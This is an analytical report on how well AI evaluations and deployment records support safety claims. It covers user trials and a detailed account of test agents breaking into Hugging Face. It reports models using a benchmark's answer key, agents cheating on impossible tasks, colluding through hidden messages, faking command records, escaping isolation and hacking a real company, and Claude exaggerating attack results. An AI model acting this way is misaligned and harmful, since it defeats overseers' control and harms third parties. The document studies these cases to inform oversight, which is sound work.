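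A model that recognises a test will not necessarily underperform on it. Most of these experiments concern misbehaviour, not ability. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing statements about being tested hardly changed the answers. Recognising the test can even raise a model's score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had guessed that its questions came from a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it.

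How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that "the model did this under these conditions" still holds, while a claim about how often it does something becomes weaker. A claim that bad behaviour stays below some limit can be false. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the acceptable limit is 10%. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability can also be false if the model has a reason to hide it.

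### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The simplest version is an inability argument, which claims that a model cannot cause a certain harm because it is not capable enough. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot help an amateur take over a defended company network. The argument needs four premises:

1. The developer has identified the ways an amateur could use the model in such an attack.
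2. The test tasks are easier than the real attack, so any model that could help with the attack would pass them.
3. The model failed the tasks even though the evaluators elicited its abilities at least as well as an attacker could.
4. The model failed by a large enough margin that likely improvements before the next test will not make it dangerous.

The first premise is hard to establish because evaluators can test only for threats they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might identify biological dangers that human experts miss.

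The second premise fails if the test contains an obstacle that the real attack does not, like the office network that stopped Mythos Preview in "Cooling Tower". Also, a task that is easier for people may not be easier for AI. Once a model passes the easier tasks, the argument no longer works. The developer must then either use harder tasks that are still easier than the attack or argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse.

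The third premise is more realistic for human misuse than for an AI system acting on its own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at getting results out of the model. Evaluators have advantages, such as access to versions without safeguards and the ability to train the model on the task, but they lose most of these if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it. An AI system acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

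The fourth premise has to cover better tools for the same model and, if the developer wants to postpone the next test, stronger successors. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the time horizon for security tasks grows about 2.4-fold in six months. Barnett and Thiergart add that a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as its supposed warning sign, and then no margin would give enough notice.

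### Do company reports justify their conclusions?

Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers often publish strong test results and then conclude that a model is not dangerous, without explaining why. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests and came close to the maximum score on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human results.

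Stein-Perlman also thinks that the companies' elicitation is often poor. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, but the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. On another test, Google DeepMind's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

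One commenter defended very high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require a model to remember things over a long project or keep learning from experience, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of little use to an attacker. If so, poor elicitation also matters less. But the commenter could not see why Anthropic considered one of its models potentially dangerous and a similar one not, and agreed that Anthropic's failure to explain this was a problem.

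The reply makes the companies' conclusions more plausible, but their reports still do not justify them. If expert-level answers are not enough to make a model dangerous, a company should explain what else an attacker would need and give evidence that the model cannot provide it. Stein-Perlman notes that a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad. GPT-4 Turbo was probably not dangerous at hacking even with a score of 100% on CyberSecEval 2, but its original 5% score was not evidence of that.

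### Deciding without proof

Developers sometimes have to act before they know whether a model is dangerous. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. It paused the parts of its internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI identified the model as its first at that level, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities.

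OpenAI's August statement meant that it could not show that the model lacked the ability, and by its September statement it had judged that the model had it. The precaution turned out to be justified in this case, but that does not show that "cannot rule out" usually means "probably can". A company that takes precautions whenever there is a small chance of disaster should expect many false alarms.

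A model can also be above one threshold and below another. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two judgments are consistent, because helping an expert team is different from making a new kind of weapon possible. So the statement "Mythos 5 is below the threshold" tells readers little unless they know which threshold is meant.

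Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive evidence. The case for acting early is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, such as a pandemic, or when the evidence would arrive only after the damage. Waiting makes the most sense when a restriction would be hard to undo or would withhold something valuable. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them, so delaying it leaves some systems open to attack.

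Kaur shows how the losses from wrong decisions determine how much evidence is needed. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss only if the odds that it is dangerous are below 1/L. If the loss from a wrongful release is 100 times the loss from a needless delay, the developer should release the model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below about 1%. If it is twice the loss, the threshold is one third.

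Starting from even odds, the developer needs evidence that reduces the odds by a factor of L. Suppose it wants to distinguish a dangerous model, which gives harmful answers to a certain share of prompts, from an acceptable one, which does so half as often. It would need this many independent prompts without a harmful answer:

| Cost ratio L | Dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts | Dangerous model gives harmful answers to 0.01% of prompts |
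|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 13,862 |
| 100 | 915 | 92,097 |

The starting odds of danger matter as much as how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a developer considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one. If other evidence has already reduced the odds of danger to 1 in 100, the developer needs no further test. Two people can therefore accept every test result and still disagree about a release, because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be or how likely danger was before testing.

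*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that using a 95% upper bound in such a calculation can backfire, though it might seem cautious. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a 26% success rate, but they are much more likely if the true rate is 1%. A regulator who treated 26% as the best estimate for every model that failed ten attempts would give the least-tested models the highest estimates, and might neglect a thoroughly tested model with a known success rate of 10%. The paper recommends using all the available information and the whole range of plausible rates.

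Developers also have options between full release and indefinite delay. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, for example, kept some of the benefit while limiting misuse. A false alarm that leads to a limited release does less harm than one that leads to a complete delay, so developers need less evidence of danger to justify limiting a release.

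## Tests with real users and working standards

A developer has to predict what people will do with a model before deciding how widely to release it. Evaluators usually give the model a complete question, but a novice may ask the wrong one or misuse the answer, and an expert may catch the model's mistakes. People may therefore achieve less or more with a model than its score suggests.

### When a score settles a decision

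*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a benchmark is enough to decide whether to use a system. No two situations with the same score can call for different decisions. If two did, someone who knew only the score could not tell which situation they were in.

In symbols, let S be the set of candidates, such as all the AI assistants that a clinic might offer its patients. Let E(s) be the benchmark's evidence about candidate s, and D(s) the right decision about it. The benchmark is complete for this decision if some rule φ turns the evidence into the right decision every time:

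D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every s in S.

Such a rule exists exactly when E(s₁) = E(s₂) always implies D(s₁) = D(s₂). If a rule exists, it must give the same decision for any two candidates with the same evidence, because its decision depends only on the evidence. Conversely, if candidates with the same evidence always need the same decision, the rule can assign that decision to that evidence.

Suppose the clinic is considering ten assistants. It wants to offer only those that help patients choose the right level of care more often than a search engine would. It knows how each assistant scored on a medical exam, but not the numbers in the two middle columns:

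| Exam score | Assistants that help patients | Assistants that do not | Does the score settle the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 3 | 1 | No |
| 70–90% | 1 | 2 | No |
| Below 70% | 0 | 3 | Yes, reject |

If the clinic knows only which of these ranges an assistant's score is in, it can be sure about three of the ten assistants. Its best policy is to accept the four with the highest scores and reject the rest, but this leads to two wrong decisions. More elaborate statistics cannot fix this, because anything the clinic calculates from the score range alone is the same for every assistant in that range.

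A different kind of evidence can help separate assistants that look alike but need different decisions. Suppose the clinic also checks whether each assistant asks patients follow-up questions. In the top group, the three useful assistants do and the useless one does not. In the middle group, the useful assistant and one of the useless ones do. The clinic still can't tell those two apart, so it can run a trial with patients for them and decide about the other eight without one.

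The condition is very strict, since a single exception among a thousand candidates makes a benchmark incomplete. An incomplete benchmark can still be useful. The exam scores reduce the clinic's wrong decisions from four to two, since without them its best policy would be to reject all ten assistants. In a more extreme case, Mansouri and Arai used the results of seven toxicity tests on chemicals to predict the result of an eighth. They classed 97.9% of cases as mixed, meaning that chemicals with identical results on the seven tests differed on the eighth. Yet predicting the majority result in each group of chemicals with identical results was wrong for only 1.19% of the chemicals. For this reason they also define a version of the condition that tolerates some error and takes into account how serious the errors are.

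Their examples come from chemistry, materials science and image recognition, so experiments with users are needed to show how often benchmarks mislead people choosing an AI assistant.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

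The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users (95% interval 1.45–2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care.

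The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in conversation with a participant. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants also failed to pass on many of the correct suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

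The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Comparing users with the models alone exaggerates how much worse the users did, because the models received a clear written description that no real patient would have. The comparison with the control group, which started from the same scenarios as the people using AI, matters more to a clinic deciding whether to offer an assistant.

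Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues collected 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not show which scenarios real people would find hard. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, calls for testing with diverse, real users, as in clinical trials of new medicines.

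All three models are now at least two years old, and the study included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. Their participants were also imagining an illness, which may have made them less careful than real patients. The study's lasting finding is that users can fail to reach the right answer even when the model has it.

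How much a language model helps may depend heavily on who uses it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial of 68 medical students. Those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one (adjusted odds ratio 7.0, 95% interval 3.8–14.4). The students may have gained so much because they know which symptoms to mention and can judge whether a suggestion makes sense, although the two studies also used different cases.

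### Laboratory work by novices

Work in a biology laboratory also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

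The trial ran from June to August 2025. At the start, participants could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 became available in the last few weeks. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The preregistered main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by about three quarters, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

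An inconclusive trial like this does not show that the uplift is zero. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, over four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

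Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a result on the registered endpoint. Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059).

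These results suggest that the models helped a little. If a government had decided beforehand that a doubling of novices' success would be alarming, it could not rule out a doubling from this trial, because both intervals include 2. But a tenfold increase would be very hard to reconcile with the data, at least for these models and users.

People did much better with AI when the task took place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63–6.87) on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that included an expert comparison. As in the Oxford study, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

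The two biology results are compatible because they concern different claims. Zhang's result supports the claim that AI gives novices useful knowledge, while the laboratory trial leaves open how much that knowledge helps them with laboratory work. Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks.

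The laboratory trial left out some obstacles an attacker would face, such as setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But it may understate the risk in other ways, because participants had only four hours of training in using language models, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

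### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experienced professionals should be better than novices at using AI and at noticing whether it helps. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks from large projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which was mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

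According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

A survey of the same developers would therefore have reported a substantial gain in speed, even though timing showed that they were slower. Working with AI may feel faster because it takes less effort, or because people do not count the time they spend checking and correcting its output. The trial is good evidence that such impressions can be badly wrong. It is weaker evidence about AI and programming in general, because it had only 16 developers, who already knew their code so well that an AI tool had less to add.

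### Participants who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They had newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer tasks on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but warned that the results were unreliable.

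| Developers | Tasks from | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates point to a gain, though both intervals include zero. The bigger problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept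 the restriction.

Holding back tasks can bias the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 10 hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. With AI, all ten would take 8 × 9.5 + 2 × 2 = 80 hours instead of 100, a saving of 20%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the developer chooses which tasks to submit before they are assigned.

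*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found a pattern that fits this explanation. The speed-up was 6% across all tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI would probably have sped up the tasks they held back even more, but nobody timed those tasks, so the size of the bias is unknown.

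METR thinks its estimates likely understate the benefit for these developers, and that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025. It calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Some other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI.

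Each alternative design has a drawback. Assigning whole people rather than single tasks to work with or without AI would stop them from choosing tasks strategically, but even more of them might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task removes the choice of task altogether, but they would then be doing work they would not otherwise do. Company-wide figures on coding output, which the next section discusses, can be collected without anyone agreeing to work without AI, but they usually lack a comparison group.

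METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design that avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

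### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Researchers also have to decide what counts as finished work. SWE-bench Verified uses a program to check whether an AI system has fixed a problem in real software, whereas in an actual project the maintainers decide which changes to merge into the code.

For a review published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to judge 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and were not told which changes were written by AI.

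The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, even though all of these had originally passed review. Standards differ between reviewers and over time, so METR measured the models against this 68% rather than 100%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automatic test scores, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 29 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

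The interval is somewhat too narrow because METR did not allow for uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%. A rough recalculation with 54% leaves a gap of about 15 points, so the main finding still holds.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the automatic tests on 60 of the 95 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes because most of the additional passing code was not good enough to merge.

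OpenAI found that some of the automatic tests also reject correct solutions. The score can therefore understate how often models solve the problems, even if it overstates how often their code is ready to use.

METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments from the maintainers and revise. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they usually have. METR found some signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this difference largely disappears when only the best model at each date is counted. The gap between maintainer acceptance and benchmark scores appeared in all three projects.

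The review may also help explain the 2025 slowdown. Models at that time could solve 40–52% of the benchmark's problems on their own, so it was surprising that they did not save developers time. The slowdown is less surprising if much of the models' code needed further work before anyone could merge it.

### Predicting effects in use

A trial meant to predict what a system will do for people should include the kinds of people who will use it and the kinds of work they will use it for. Researchers should also count the people who refuse to take part and the tasks that participants withhold. METR discovered the bias in its second trial only because it asked developers about both. Without their answers, the estimated time saving of 4% might have seemed sound.

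The right control group depends on the decision. A study of whether AI in general helps novices in a laboratory should have a control group without AI, and Hong and colleagues even blocked the AI summaries in search engines. A developer deciding whether to release one more model should instead compare people using the new model with people using the best model already available. A comparison with people who have no AI would credit the new model with help that users could already get from earlier models.

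Researchers should fix the main endpoint in advance, and it should be the outcome people care about, such as a merged change or a completed procedure. In the laboratory trial, the result on the cell-growing task depended on which participants were counted. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%, among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. If the researchers had been free to choose between these analyses afterwards, they could have reported either a success or a failure. It is also sensible to record intermediate steps when few people are likely to finish.

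The number of participants a trial needs depends on the smallest effect that matters and on how many people will succeed without help. Experts can badly misjudge the second figure. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the novices without language models would complete the three core tasks, nearly twice the true rate. A larger pilot would have shown the researchers that they needed easier tasks, more time or more people.

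Finally, the models should be current, which is difficult when a trial is long. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the laboratory work ended. At the rates METR estimated in January 2026, the time horizon on software tasks doubles between one and two times in six months. Researchers could shorten the delay by preparing the tasks, scoring and analysis in advance, then repeating the trial with new participants whenever a much stronger model appears. They would have to keep the tasks secret and include a group using the older model each time, so that they don't mistake a difference between participants for a difference between models.

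## What counts as evidence from deployment

A trial with real users can take months to publish, and it misses people who refuse to take part. Records of ordinary use avoid both problems because they can come from current models and cover whoever uses them. But the people in these records were not randomly assigned to use the AI system, and the records often leave out failed attempts.

What deployment evidence can support depends on what the records include:

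| Kind of evidence | Records needed | Usual errors | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented case | What the system did, its version and instructions, and what people contributed | Guessing at motives, or crediting the system with human work | This system did this once, under these conditions |
| Rate | All events of a defined kind, and all the uses that could have led to one | Missing events, or a denominator that does not fit the question | This happens about this often in this kind of use |
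| Comparison | Outcomes for similar people with and without the system | Users who differ from non-users in other ways | The system changed this outcome for these users by about this much |
| Effect on a total | Output, employment or harm across a whole field, and an estimate of what it would have been otherwise | Counting gains that came at someone else's expense | The system changed the total by about this much |

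This ordering is a synthesis, not an established scale. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) similarly distinguishes knowledge about particular settings, which it compares to medical case reports, from systematic knowledge across many organisations, which it compares to monitoring diseases in a population. Claims further down the table are broader, but the evidence for them is not more reliable. Findings from a well-documented case can be far more certain than an estimate of total employment.

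### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company could reconstruct much of what the attacker did, but it did not know which model the agents ran on.

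The agents came from an OpenAI test that used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without its usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability, but tried to keep them off the internet. Most of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

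METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the test became an attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach, and others found them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

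Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. (As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check.) They therefore hoped to learn how the scoring worked by finding records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data and then run the agents' commands. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one part of one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents had taken part by the time Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

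### What the logs establish

The strongest evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is that two companies' records matched. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with an intruder. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service. Hugging Face published its first report before it knew OpenAI was involved, so it cannot have adjusted that report to fit OpenAI's.

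The agents' motive is less certain. A log of commands can show that someone copied a file, but it rarely shows why. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, in a later timeline of about 17,600 actions quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR could read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

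METR's evidence also has gaps. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete these were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although small parts of many transcripts were missing. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it would have had more trouble spotting more convincing ones.

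There was far too much material for people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two datasets. METR could not rule out that it was also being deceptive. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

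These problems affect some claims more than others. The true number of attackers could easily be 650 or 750, but only a much bigger error would undermine the finding that hundreds of agents cooperated. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope of the investigation at OpenAI.

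### Why a test that escaped is evidence about the real world

Once the agents got out onto the internet, OpenAI still controlled the scoring but not the task or the tools. Hugging Face was a working company with its own monitoring and security staff, whereas AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" had no active defenders. The break-in therefore shows that such agents can get into at least one real, monitored system.

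The break-in is also evidence of a tendency. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack its test network, whereas OpenAI's agents had instructions to use one specific vulnerability against one assigned program and attacked a different target anyway. METR found that the agents recognised this was outside their task. The break-in also appears to be an attack that AI carried out alone from beginning to end, and Bengio and colleagues had found no such attack by late 2025. People launched the agents and gave them hacking tasks, but there is no sign that anyone directed the attack.

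The conditions were unusual, however. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and they ran without the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions. The case supports the claim that models at this level can break into a real company without human direction when they run in large numbers and without safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about what one agent with normal safeguards would do for an ordinary customer. The unusual conditions are less reassuring for AI developers, who routinely turn off safeguards to test their models.

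### An espionage campaign that one company could see

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, its report of a largely automated break-in. The company says it detected suspicious activity in mid-September. According to SecureWorld's summary of the findings, *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80–90% of the intrusion work and targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers breached a small number of their targets.

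Outsiders could check very little of this. They could test whether Claude could do the kind of work described, but they had neither the attackers' conversations with it nor the names of the victims. Security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file signatures that other organisations can look for in their own systems. A victim might have used these to confirm Anthropic's account independently, as Hugging Face's records later confirmed OpenAI's.

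The 80–90% figure is especially hard to interpret. An AI agent can issue hundreds of commands while a person makes one decision, so the AI's share will be much larger if work is measured in commands than in hours of skilled work. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work, so some of the automated work was useless to the attackers.

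The best reason to be cautious about the report is that everything in it depends on one company's records. Anthropic's motives are a weaker reason because they are mixed. Admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing, but a story about how capable the product is and how well the company polices it is good publicity. The report is credible testimony that a mostly automated campaign took place, but it is not good enough evidence to establish how much of the work humans did.

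### Dividing the credit for a discovery

The same problem arises with scientific discoveries. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Either account could be true. If the group's findings already contained most of the answer, Claude's contribution might have been to confirm or explain it. If they contained only a puzzling observation, Claude might have supplied the main idea. To find out which, an outsider would need a dated record of what the group knew beforehand, everything people gave the model, and what it produced. The outsider would also need to know who chose the problem, selected the promising suggestions, and did the laboratory work.

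Even with complete records, there may be no correct way to divide the credit into percentages. If the group would not have made the discovery without Claude, and Claude would not have made it without the group's findings, then both contributions were necessary, and saying that Claude did 40% of the work would add nothing. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each contribution. Researchers could give the same model the same problem without the Copenhagen findings, and give those findings to other experts who do not use the model. If only the experts succeeded, that would suggest the findings mattered more than the model. To support the claim that Claude discovered the system alone, the model would have to succeed without the findings.

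### From cases to rates

To find out how often something happens, somebody also has to count the occasions on which it could have happened but did not. The choice of denominator can change the answer completely. METR's figures on the Hugging Face attack allow at least three rates:

- More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it.
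- About 58% of the roughly 1,200 agents that ever used the board took part.
- At most about 3.5% of all the agents in these tests took part, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

The 90% figure is for agents that were already cheating together, and the 3.5% figure is for agents that OpenAI had simply started on a test. Neither figure measures the chance that another round of testing would lead to a break-in. Because the agents recruited one another, the whole attack counts as one event when estimating that chance, and the denominator is the number of comparable rounds.

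People can misread incident reports, such as those on self-driving cars. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses California's reports of disengagements, in which a self-driving system hands over control or a human driver takes it. The companies chose their own routes and conditions, so one that tested on quiet suburban roads could look safer than one that tested in a busy city. National crash reports may list the same crash more than once, and they don't include the miles driven. If one company has twice as many crashes as another but drives ten times as far, its crash rate is a fifth as high.

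A better study compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. It has a denominator, miles driven, but the comparison is fair only if the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. Waymo was also involved in the study, because it had the mileage data. Lin and colleagues do not want to exclude companies from such research, since nobody else may be able to do it, but they ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

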